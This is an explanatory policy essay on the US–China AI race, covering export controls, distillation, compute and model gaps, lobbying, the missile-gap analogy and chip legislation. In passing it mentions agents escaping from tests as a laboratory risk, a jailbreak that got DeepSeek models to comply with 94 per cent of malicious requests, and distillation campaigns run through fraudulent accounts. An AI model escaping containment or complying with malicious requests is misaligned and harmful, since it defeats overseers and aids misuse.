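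Anthropic has said that action against smuggling and distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months. If China kept going at full speed, a one-year delay for American developers would use up all of a 12-month lead and half of a 24-month one, and a two-year delay would use up either. Many experts think the lead today is only a few months, which would allow some extra testing but not the year or two that Amodei hopes for. A long slowdown would therefore require China to slow down as well.

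In *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, Aditya Sinha objects that Amodei is asking the United States to slow down and widen its lead at the same time. Sinha uses Roussel and colleagues' model to argue that a laggard stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and that taking away its chips won't have that effect. He is right about what would make a laggard pause. But in the same model, a laggard with fewer chips is also less likely to win, so export controls can still reduce the total risk.

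Amodei's plan could also make China more hostile. According to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called it an attempt "to curb China's AI development". In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants, and why Americans should expect to control an AI powerful enough to provide it. These objections suggest that American officials should judge each measure by its effect on Chinese fears as well as by the months it adds to the US lead, though they do not show that a lead is useless.

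Amodei (2026) defended the strategy in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He describes a "race to the top", in which a company adopts a good safety practice and its rivals copy it to attract staff and customers. He wrote that this works best for a company in the lead, but conceded that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He also said that Anthropic had several times given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. If so, the company has sometimes been more careful than a purely competitive team would be.

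The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied that Anthropic's approach encourages others to copy its precautions but also to race to superintelligence. He thinks the precautions are still far too weak to make up for the added racing. Whether he is right depends on how much sooner dangerous systems arrive because of Anthropic and how much safer it makes them. In his essay, Amodei gives examples of rivals copying good practices but does not estimate how much time is lost.

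### Evidence from other industries

The main objection to this argument is that governments have long competed for business, and researchers often find no race to the bottom. In the 1990s the political scientist David Vogel described a "California effect". Congress had let California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the country. Carmakers wanted to sell in California's large market, so they built cleaner cars, and other states and the federal government later adopted similar standards. Companies that already met the strict standard had a reason to support it elsewhere, because it put pressure on competitors that didn't.

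Researchers who study "pollution havens" ask whether factories move to places with weak environmental rules. In a 2017 review that Abiri cites, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato concluded that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness and can encourage companies to invent cleaner technology. For many factories, wages, transport and access to customers matter more than the cost of controlling pollution.

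These findings are a good reason to doubt claims that any AI rule will drive the industry to China. An American laboratory can't easily move its chips, power supply and skilled staff to avoid a safety test. A California effect could also occur within the United States and among its allies, since a company may find it cheaper to sell one version of a model everywhere.

The comparison is weaker for a race to AGI. A government that expects second place to mean permanent defeat has much more reason to cut corners than a carmaker whose higher costs lose it some sales but which can recover the next year. The models of decisive races predict this. The California effect also depends on foreign companies wanting to sell in the stricter market, but the United States and China are restricting each other's technology. Even where Chinese companies sell abroad, a rule about finished products does little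 about risks inside the laboratory, such as agents escaping from a test.

Studies of factories that move, or of governments that lower their standards, can also miss rules that never came into force. This matters for AI because many of the proposed safeguards are new. A government worried about China may decline to adopt a testing requirement without lowering any existing standard. To detect this effect, researchers would have to examine which bills and draft rules officials dropped, and why.

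## The case that the race is overstated

Supporters of speed and critics of racing disagree about what to do, but most think being first matters a great deal. American officials talk the same way. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has said the country "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race". Ryan Hass, host of a podcast for the think tank Brookings (2026), noted that the administration often uses the race to explain why it limits regulation of AI companies.

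Sceptics accept that the two countries compete, but they doubt that a safeguard could cost either one a decisive victory. They make three separate claims:

- AI has no finish line, and knowledge spreads so quickly that being first wins little.
- Money, talent and compute decide who is ahead, and light regulation makes little difference.
- The story of a shared sprint to AGI came mainly from Americans who had something to gain from it.

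A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Being first when knowledge leaks

The space race ended when astronauts landed on the Moon. In *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), law professors Arbel and Tokson argue that AI has no such endpoint, because each country keeps adding capabilities and the other keeps catching up. To win for good, a country would have to use a temporary lead to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research, or threaten it with annihilation. They think officials who want that should say so openly.

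People who think the race is overstated can point to several cases of AI companies catching up quickly. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model built to reason through a problem before answering. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed competitors that the approach worked, and DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. Developers can also copy a competitor through distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese developers did this using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude.

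Arbel and Tokson conclude that the faster America builds advanced AI, the sooner China will have it too. Suppose Chinese developers always take four months to match an American release. If American developers reach a dangerous capability in 24 months instead of 36, Chinese developers reach it in 28 months instead of 40. The lead is still four months, and both countries have the dangerous system a year sooner. However, if American models improve 50 per cent faster, Chinese models are 50 per cent further behind in capability at any given time, even though they still trail by four months.

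Copying explains only part of China's progress. Kyle Chan, a fellow at Brookings, told a House committee that distillation can improve a model only so much, and that American researchers recognise innovations in Chinese laboratories' papers. His testimony supports the claim that no lead lasts, but weakens the idea that China's pace depends on America's.

A few countries have kept their lead in stealth aircraft and the most advanced lithography machines for decades, because these products require enormous investment and skills that engineers learn on the job. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that such technologies spread slowly, but think AI is different because it spreads through research papers, public products and staff who change jobs. If they are right, a country could lose its lead in AI models quickly even while it keeps a long lead in the machines that make AI chips.

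AI that improves itself could be another exception. Arbel and Tokson expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and electricity to slow such a system, letting rivals catch up once their own systems reach the same stage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite view, which it calls the dominance doctrine. Like Amodei in his case for export controls, its supporters expect even a small lead to keep growing once AI does most of the research.

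Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher and one of the best-known critics of the race story, calls it "the most dangerous fiction". Yet Amadori and colleagues quote him as accepting that AI could at some point let the leader keep its advantage indefinitely. Amodei said in September 2026 that AI was speeding up work on its own successors, which makes that possibility harder to dismiss. But his statement doesn't show whether the gains will compound or run into the limits that Arbel and Tokson expect.

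### What a temporary lead is worth

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy under Biden, thinks a single winner is unlikely. In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), he says each country may lead in different parts of AI, with the United States ahead in the most advanced services and China ahead in cheaper models and in machines that use AI. In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre count at least five contests. In four of them, the countries compete to build the best models, use them in national security agencies, spread them through the economy, and supply the rest of the world. The fifth is a race to the bottom, which Kahl would rather both countries avoid.

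A country that has the best model may also not be using it. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, the technology executive Alvin Graylin points out that the American military can take more than a year to certify a model for sensitive work. He cites reports that it used a 20-month-old model to plan recent operations in Iran. A laboratory's lead of a few months may therefore never matter in combat. Officials could also take his example as a reason to shorten certification, which is itself a safeguard.

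But a contest without a finish line can still give the leader power. Britain's industrial and naval lead in the nineteenth century shaped world politics for decades. Dmitri Alperovitch, who heads the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a hearing that the country with the best models and infrastructure would probably win the 21st century (Washington Examiner, *The US-China AI war heats up*). Kahl also wants the United States to stay ahead. In *Peril and Promise in the U.S.-China AI Race* (Chivvis and Kahl, 2025), he says that Chinese models could spread the Communist Party's values if the world came to depend on them.

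A short lead can also have lasting effects. Rendall and colleagues warn that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computer systems. A few months' advantage in hacking could be enough to plant malicious software that would remain after the advantage had gone.

Graylin notes that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. A Lowy Institute commentary tests the view that AI has no clear end point by comparing AI with nuclear weapons, which did transform warfare. The Soviet Union lost relatively little by getting the bomb four years late, but would have lost a great deal by never getting it. If AI works the same way, a country has good reason to stay close to the front but much less reason to drop a safeguard to be first.

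### Money, talent and compute

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that regulation matters less than either side assumes. In 2023 China began requiring developers to register and test generative AI before offering it to the public. Sheehan (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* that some companies waited months for approval, and others turned to industrial uses of AI instead. China's best models were already far behind American ones then, but by early 2025 its leading labs were competing with American labs.

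Sheehan attributes this partly to China's large supply of researchers and to the engineering resources of its technology companies. He thinks American companies have since regained some of their advantage because they have much more capital and compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion on AI in 2025 alone.

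China's record shows that a country can regulate AI and still catch up, though Chinese companies might have caught up sooner without the rules. The rules applied mainly to public release, so a laboratory could keep training its next model while it waited for approval. A rule that restricted training would not allow this. Sheehan doesn't claim that regulation helped China catch up, and he credits officials with writing narrow rules that they could revise quickly. His evidence is strongest as a reply to people who oppose even modest tests before release.

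The claim that compute decides the contest is also hard to reconcile with the claim that leads don't last. If having enough chips keeps a country ahead, its lead depends on factories and capital, which are hard to copy. But if Chinese laboratories can match American models with far fewer chips, compute matters less than Sheehan suggests. Both claims can be true if compute determines who releases the best model first, while rivals soon learn to build something similar for less. In that case, light safeguards would hardly set the leader back, but export controls would not keep it ahead for long.

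According to Graylin, the Chinese government made companies seek approval to buy Nvidia's H200 chips even after the United States had allowed the sales. A government determined to reach AGI first would have a strong reason to let its laboratories buy every chip they could, unless it thought ending its dependence on American chips was worth a short delay.

### How the race became a lobbying argument

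Ó hÉigeartaigh later wrote a paper with Coleman Snell and two Transformer journalists about who promoted the race story. Transformer summarised the findings in the article about Silicon Valley and Washington mentioned earlier. One of the space-race comparisons made after China's 2017 plan came from an article in *The Atlantic* that, according to Transformer, was sponsored content involving the defence contractor Booz Allen.

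Companies soon used the story of a race with China to argue against regulation. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate after the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had misused data from millions of Facebook users. He warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would leave the country behind Chinese competitors. Two years earlier, while trying to win over the Chinese government, he had gone jogging in Tiananmen Square as a publicity stunt.

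In 2024 California's legislature considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models before release. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, which urged Californians to contact their representatives and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". The governor later vetoed the bill. The following year the American Edge Project, an advocacy group that Meta funds, ran Facebook and television advertisements about the AI race with China. Its chief executive argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow American innovation and help China surge ahead.

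The spending grew as the 2026 midterm elections approached. OpenAI's Greg Brockman and Andreessen Horowitz launched Leading the Future, a super PAC (a political fund that can raise and spend unlimited amounts if it does not coordinate with candidates). It raised more than $100 million to support pro-industry candidates and oppose policies that it said would help China gain "global AI superiority". OpenAI's 2025 submission to the White House mentioned China more than 30 times.

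Defence companies cited the rivalry when asking for contracts as well as lighter rules. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States on AI. Scale won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. The AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the arms-race framing "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them government support.

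People who feared AI also helped create the idea of a US–China race. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo traces part of this idea to researchers who wanted to limit access to compute to prevent misuse of advanced AI. In 2021 and 2022 their concern shifted from misuse in general to China, and it influenced the Biden administration's chip controls. Amodei had warned in 2017 that a race between the two countries could cause "safety catastrophes". Triolo writes that by 2025 Amodei had become a firm supporter of beating China to AGI.

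This history is good evidence that companies expect to gain from talking about China and think the argument works on voters and officials. It doesn't show that they disbelieve the argument, or that the argument changed any lawmaker's vote. Zuckerberg's change of tone looks opportunistic, but Chinese technology companies had also become stronger competitors by 2018.

The lobbying is even weaker evidence about whether the race is real, because companies would make the same argument either way. Suppose a company would warn that China was close behind in 95 per cent of cases where it was true and 90 per cent of cases where it was false. Someone who put the chance at 50 per cent before hearing the warning should raise it only to 51 per cent afterwards. Learning that the company stood to profit is no reason to drop below 50 per cent, because an interested party can still be right. Finding out whether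 the race is real requires looking at Chinese models, budgets and decisions.

Sceptics' interests deserve the same scrutiny, though having an interest doesn't make them wrong either. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China, and Nvidia has billions of dollars at stake in the export controls it criticises.

### The missile gap

In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on a rocket designed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. American intelligence agencies then estimated that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles within a few years. Journalists and Democratic politicians, including Senator John F. Kennedy, accused President Dwight Eisenhower of letting a "missile gap" open. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged belief in the gap by boasting about how many missiles his factories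 were making.

The Soviet Union had only about four intercontinental missiles ready to launch in 1961, and the United States had far more. The first Soviet model was too big and expensive to deploy in large numbers.

Several people who warned about the missile gap had something to gain. Kennedy used it as an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The Air Force wanted more missiles and bombers, and it usually gave higher estimates of the Soviet force than the Army and Navy did. But self-interest can't explain the whole mistake, since analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency also overestimated the number of Soviet missiles, though their agency wasn't seeking more weapons. They had seen only part of Soviet territory and knew that the Soviet Union could build large rockets.

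American satellites began photographing the Soviet Union in August 1960, and the better evidence led intelligence agencies to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers in September 1961. The correction did not stop the American build-up. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap. The next month Kennedy asked Congress to pay for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman missiles, and the United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen. Kennedy also wanted missiles that could survive a surprise attack, so the false estimate was not the only reason for the build-up.

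Fear of a surprise missile attack also affected safety. The Air Force kept some bombers in the air armed with nuclear weapons so that an attack on their bases could not destroy them all. One crashed in Spain in 1966 and another in Greenland in 1968, and both crashes scattered radioactive material. The Air Force stopped the flights only after the second crash, more than six years after satellites had disproved the missile gap.

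The comparison with AI is useful but inexact. Americans in the 1950s misjudged how many weapons the Soviet Union had. Today anyone can test a Chinese model once its developer releases it, so a similar mistake about its capabilities would probably not last long. The sceptics think Americans have misjudged what China is trying to do. Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, for instance, wrote in *Against racing to AGI* (2025) that a race to AGI had not started, though some people seemed to believe it had. Intentions are harder to check than the number of missiles, and they can change after a government has made its plans.

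### How a false belief could start a race

By about 1970 the Soviet Union had overtaken the United States in land-based intercontinental missiles. Historians disagree about how much the American build-up caused the Soviet one, but by then American fears about Soviet missiles had a real basis.

Arbel and Tokson worry that AI could follow the same path. If the United States spends more on AI because it believes it is in a race, Chinese officials may see that spending as a threat and spend more in response. American officials would then take China's response as proof that they had been right. Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which each country's efforts to protect itself make the other feel less safe. *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), an anthology from Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, raises the same concern. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other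 experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that the contributors think the idea of a race is powerful less because it is accurate than because believing it can make it true.

Graylin compares the situation to a stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare alone. He treats superintelligence as the stag, but that is an odd fit, since one country might be able to build it without the other's help. Joint restraint fits the game better, because it works only if both countries take part. Suppose each country values the possible outcomes like this:

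| What the two countries do | Value to this country |
|---|---|
| Both hold back | 10 |
| It races and the other holds back | 8 |
| Both race | 4 |
| It holds back and the other races | 0 |

Neither country wants a race. But if one thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the other will race, holding back is worth 6 on average (0.6 × 10) and racing is worth 6.4 (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 4), so it races. Racing becomes the better choice once that chance exceeds one in three, so a rumour or a boastful speech could be enough to start a race.

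The result changes if racing alone is worth 12 instead of 8. Each country then does better by racing whatever it expects the other to do, so correcting a false belief about the other's plans doesn't help. This is the main reply to the sceptics, which *Counter considerations on AI arms races* describes as the common claim that China would race regardless of what the United States did. China's 2017 plan partly supports that claim, because its government set out to lead the world in AI before the United States had restricted its access to advanced chips. But wanting to lead an industry by 2030 is very different from racing to AGI whatever the consequences.

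There is some evidence that American rhetoric affects the debate over AI safety in China. The White House published its AI Action Plan in July 2025, during a conference in Shanghai. According to Transformer, a Chinese participant told one meeting there that the plan's opening line about a race for global dominance made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. One participant's remark doesn't show how senior officials reacted, but it describes one way that talk of a race could weaken safeguards in China as well as in the United States.

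Some Americans have also proposed the kind of project they feared China was building. Altman's 2017 claim about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" seems to have been untrue. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. If the United States had adopted it, Chinese officials would have had much better evidence that the United States was racing than Altman had offered about China.

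## Who leads in AI money, chips and models

The United States leads China in AI spending, compute and the quality of its best models, but its lead is much larger on some of these measures than on others. American AI companies attract about 23 times as much private investment as Chinese ones, and the United States has roughly five times as much compute. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of only seven months.

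The seven-month figure comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks chips and models. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many tests into one score, and the gap is the time Chinese developers take to match a score reached by an American model. The website *US vs China* collects investment totals from Stanford University's annual AI Index and ratings from Arena, where users vote for the better of two anonymous answers. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) gives the score that Xiaomi, a Chinese company, claims for its model on an index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis.

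Compute is harder to compare because the figures measure different things. Nvidia reports its data-centre revenue, while the figures for its Chinese competitor Huawei are numbers of chips. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* bases China's share of the world's compute on how much power the chips draw, in gigawatts, rather than how much work they do.

| Measure | United States | China | Date | Source |
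|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned capex | $650 billion in 2026 (four companies) | Over $53 billion in three years (Alibaba) | April 2026 | Brookings |
| Private AI investment | $285.9 billion | $12.4 billion | 2025 | *US vs China* |
| Compute, by location | About 75% of the world total | 15% | May 2025 | Epoch AI |
| Compute, by owner | 71% (five companies) | About 11%, in gigawatts | End of 2025 for the US figure | Epoch AI; Europe 2031 |
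| Chip output | Nvidia: $107.6 billion of data-centre revenue in one quarter | Huawei: 750,000 of its latest AI chips expected in 2026 | October 2026; April 2026 | Nvidia; Brookings |
| Best models, in months | Ahead | 7 months behind on average (range 4 to 14) | Since 2023 | Epoch AI |
| Best models, by user votes | Ahead | 2.7 points behind | March 2026 | *US vs China* |
| Artificial Analysis index | 58 (Claude Opus 5.5) | 46.3 (MiMo-V2.6-Pro) | September 2026 | Artificial Analysis; SiliconANGLE |

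### What the money buys

The American companies kept raising their spending plans during 2026. Tom's Hardware (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, added up the plans after the first-quarter results, and Amazon and Alphabet have raised theirs since. The *Financial Times* reported in December 2025 that ByteDance, which owns TikTok, planned to spend 160 billion yuan, or about $23 billion, in 2026. That plan and a third of Alibaba's three-year budget add up to about $41 billion, less than 6 per cent of that $725 billion. The comparison is rough, because Amazon's capex also pays for warehouses and the Chinese figure leaves out Tencent and other companies that spend heavily.

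Converting yuan to dollars at the market rate understates what Chinese companies get for their money, because buildings and engineers cost less in China. If Alibaba spends $18 billion a year, with 60 per cent going on chips at world prices and the rest on things that cost half as much as in the United States, the same data centres would cost an American company about $25 billion. Microsoft's $80 billion in 2025 would then be about three times Alibaba's spending instead of more than four times. But Chinese chips may cost more than Nvidia's for the same amount of work, which would offset some of the saving.

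The private investment figures exaggerate the gap for a different reason. They mostly cover money invested in young companies, so they leave out most government funding and what companies such as Alibaba and Google spend from their own revenue. China has a new $138 billion state venture fund, and Brookings lists robots and other machines that use AI among the fund's main targets. Chinese officials expected to raise that sum over about 20 years, partly from private investors, so the fund would average about $7 billion a year across several technologies. Even if all of that went to AI and none of it was already included in the private total, American private investment would still be about 15 times as large.

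### A large gap in compute and a small one in models

Global compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, it grows fivefold in about 16 months. A country with a fifth of America's compute therefore has about as much as the United States had 16 months earlier, and its models would be about 16 months behind if compute alone determined quality. Chinese models have been seven months behind, so their developers seem to have made up the other nine months by other means.

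Kyle Chan of Brookings thinks Chinese developers probably did this through a mix of efficient design, smuggled chips, rented compute in other countries and distillation. Many Chinese models use a "mixture of experts", which splits a model into parts and runs only a few of them for each word, so a very large model costs less to use. Chinese developers have also worked hard on quantisation, which stores a model's internal numbers less precisely to save memory. American companies use both methods too, but Chinese companies depend on them more.

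National totals are also a poor measure of how much compute one developer can put into its next model. American companies use many of their chips to answer paying customers' questions, and several laboratories split the rest. A Chinese company that concentrates its chips on research could come closer to an American rival than the totals suggest.

The totals are uncertain. Epoch's estimate that China has 15 per cent comes from a database that covers only about 10 to 20 per cent of the performance of the world's AI clusters, according to *US vs China*. The database sorts chips by location, so it would count chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia as Malaysian. Measuring shares in gigawatts, by contrast, makes China look stronger than it is, because Huawei's systems need more electricity than American ones for the same work.

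Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly at home. Nvidia had at least 90 per cent of China's AI chip market before 2023, but Chinese companies had nearly 41 per cent in 2025, and Huawei made about half of those sales. Cambricon, another Chinese chipmaker, plans to deliver 500,000 AI chips in 2026, which with Huawei's 750,000 makes 1.25 million. If each provides half the compute of Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, together they will equal 625,000 H100s. That would add less than 4 per cent to the world's AI compute, which Stanford HAI puts at the equivalent of 17.1 million H100s, but it could add about a third to the compute China owns.

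China's main difficulty is making enough advanced chips. Its factories cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print very fine circuits. They use older machines and print each fine pattern in several passes. Every pass adds cost and another chance of an error, so more of the finished chips don't work. Even so, Chinese chipmakers hope to increase their output of advanced chips from 20,000 wafers a year to 100,000 within a year or two. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.)

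### How far behind the models are

A second estimate from Epoch AI puts the best open-weight models an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January 2026. This estimate includes American open-weight models and excludes closed Chinese ones, so it does not measure China's current lag, even though many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. It also covers a shorter period than the estimate of a seven-month average lag, so the difference between the two figures does not show that China has been catching up.

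Both estimates use released models, and release dates depend partly on how long a company tests a model. If an American laboratory spends three months testing a finished model and a Chinese one releases its model immediately, a seven-month gap between releases means a ten-month gap in research. More American testing would shrink the measured lead even if the research lead stayed the same.

Comparisons between models also depend on the choice of tests. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. On the 35 tests that Moonshot published, K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's stronger Claude Fable 5 on only 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). A developer can choose tests that suit its model or train the model on similar questions, so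 results from outside testers are more reliable.

The gap looks small in user votes. If the leading models on Arena score about 1,500, a gap of 2.7 per cent is about 40 points, which under Arena's scoring formula implies that users prefer the American answer about 56 per cent of the time. People mostly ask chatbots things that any good model can handle, so their votes may be a poor measure of how models do on the long programming or hacking tasks where a few months of progress matter most.

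Price also affects which models people use. Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, partly because anyone can download them and run them cheaply. Airbnb relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen models for its customer service agent. A company can choose Qwen because it is good enough, without thinking it is the best model available.

The evidence suggests a lead of several months. Trump's estimate of a year is within the range Epoch has measured since 2023, but well above the average.

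Chinese models are also behind on safeguards. In 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's models with a common jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safety training. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

### Learning from a rival's answers

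Companies routinely distill their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The dispute is about Chinese companies doing this to American models without permission. According to Brookings, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have documented campaigns similar to the one Anthropic reported, in which networks of accounts hid who was querying the models. American companies now share information to help stop these campaigns.

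The 16 million exchanges that Anthropic counted would make up only a small part of a model's training data. If each averaged 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), they would total 32 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion, more than 400 times as many. But developers use distilled answers near the end of training, when a few billion tokens of careful reasoning can improve a model more than the same amount of ordinary web text. Distillation could save a developer much of the work of discovering how to train a model to reason, though the model's general knowledge would still have to come from other data.

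Outsiders can't easily check how much Chinese companies gained from these campaigns. The American companies can see which accounts asked what, but not what a competitor later did with the answers. They also have a commercial interest in presenting a rival's success as copying.

### Approving the H200

After the first US chip controls in October 2022, Nvidia designed weaker chips that it could legally sell in China. DeepSeek trained V3 and R1 on one of them, the H800. The Biden administration tightened the controls in 2023 and 2024, and in January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a plan to license advanced chips worldwide. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

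In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. He had recently met Xi, and Jensen Huang had been lobbying him for months. The H200 performs about as many calculations per second as the H100 but has more memory. The following month the Commerce Department began reviewing each application instead of usually refusing it. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), Nvidia could sell China at most half as many chips as it sold to American customers, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The chips are made in Taiwan, so bringing them to the United States for testing made them subject to a 25 per cent tariff. The tariff gave the government a share of the sales without taxing exports, which the US Constitution forbids.

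By May 2026 the department had approved 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips out of the 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship, according to The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026). If China owned 11 per cent of the world's compute, the approved chips would have increased its stock by nearly half, and the full 3.4 million would have almost tripled it. Alibaba alone wanted about 950,000 and got approval for 75,000. More than 30 per cent of the approved chips were for companies now on the Pentagon's list of firms linked to the Chinese military. But Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants* notes that Alibaba, Baidu and the carmaker BYD were not on the list when officials approved their licences. Tencent had been on it since January 2025.

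None of the approved chips had shipped by May. In July a Commerce official told Congress that shipments had begun but were very few, according to Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026). The main obstacle by then was the Chinese government, which wanted its companies to buy Chinese chips. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several big Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

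Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips, the family that includes the H200, to China in the three months to October 25. If all were H200s at $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, or 9 per cent of the number Washington had approved. On November 17 the company said it had stopped the shipments, but it did not explain why. The approvals are good evidence of what the Trump administration was willing to allow, but China gained much less compute than they permitted.

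### Closing the rental route

A Chinese company could also avoid the controls by renting chips that never entered China. In November the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop this, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Anyone who exports advanced American chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre, wherever it is, will use them to give Chinese companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". The rule took effect on November 19, and data centres that already provide this much compute to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence.

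The department calculates a chip's total processing performance by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do each second by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which comes to about 15,800 units. The limit therefore equals about 760 H100s. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, which are about as powerful as H100s by this measure, so the limit would stop a Chinese company from renting a similar cluster without a licence.

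Data centres that share computing work count as one, so an owner cannot avoid the limit by splitting a cluster between two buildings. A Chinese company might still rent a few hundred chips from each of several unconnected data centres. It could use them to answer customers' questions, but they would be much less useful for training a frontier model, because the chips in a training run have to exchange results constantly.

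Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His reaction suggests that rented chips had been important to Chinese developers. The newspaper also reports on a study of leading Chinese open-weight models. Numerical patterns in the models suggested that their developers had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States bans from sale to China. The patterns couldn't show whether the developers had smuggled the chips in or rented them abroad.

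The rule may face a legal challenge. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had previously advised that renting out computing power was not an export and had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access. The department's export control bureau, BIS (2026), announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it. WilmerHale takes this unusual wording as a sign that the agencies disagreed.

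The rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including a control on exporting the weights of advanced models. Weights are the internal numbers needed to run a copy of a model. The repeal changed little in practice because the administration had already said it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule.

### The defence bill

Congress has been trying to write tighter controls into law so that a president cannot trade them away. The Gain AI Act would have given American buyers first claim on advanced chips, but in 2025 Nvidia and the White House persuaded lawmakers to remove it from the annual defence bill. Lawmakers tried again in July 2026 with three new measures, which the Chinese government called a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

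The measures gained support after the November scandal over Huang's ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore firm in the smuggling allegations. Huang resigned, but Nvidia's board reinstated him 11 days later, after Trump lobbied its members, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). A Democratic congressman said Huang conceded under oath on December 1 that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. Huang said in writing that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*.

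Two days later Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker to approve adding the three measures to the defence bill. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, describes what they would do:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips.
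- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track exported chips.
- The Match Act would restrict sales of more chipmaking tools, first through talks with allies and then through controls on foreign companies.

Lawmakers had already softened some of this. The November draft of the AI Overwatch Act would have banned the sales permanently. An earlier version of the Match Act would have stopped companies such as ASML from servicing certain machines in China, while the current version would let them do so with American permission. Congress had not passed the defence bill by December 4, but it has passed one every year for half a century. Lawmakers knew a year earlier that the chips mattered for AI, so the scandal probably explains why they changed their minds better than any new discovery about Chinese models.

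### Whether the controls preserve the lead

Brookings' Kyle Chan argues that the controls have slowed Chinese AI for now but have also pushed China to build a chip industry that could do without American technology.

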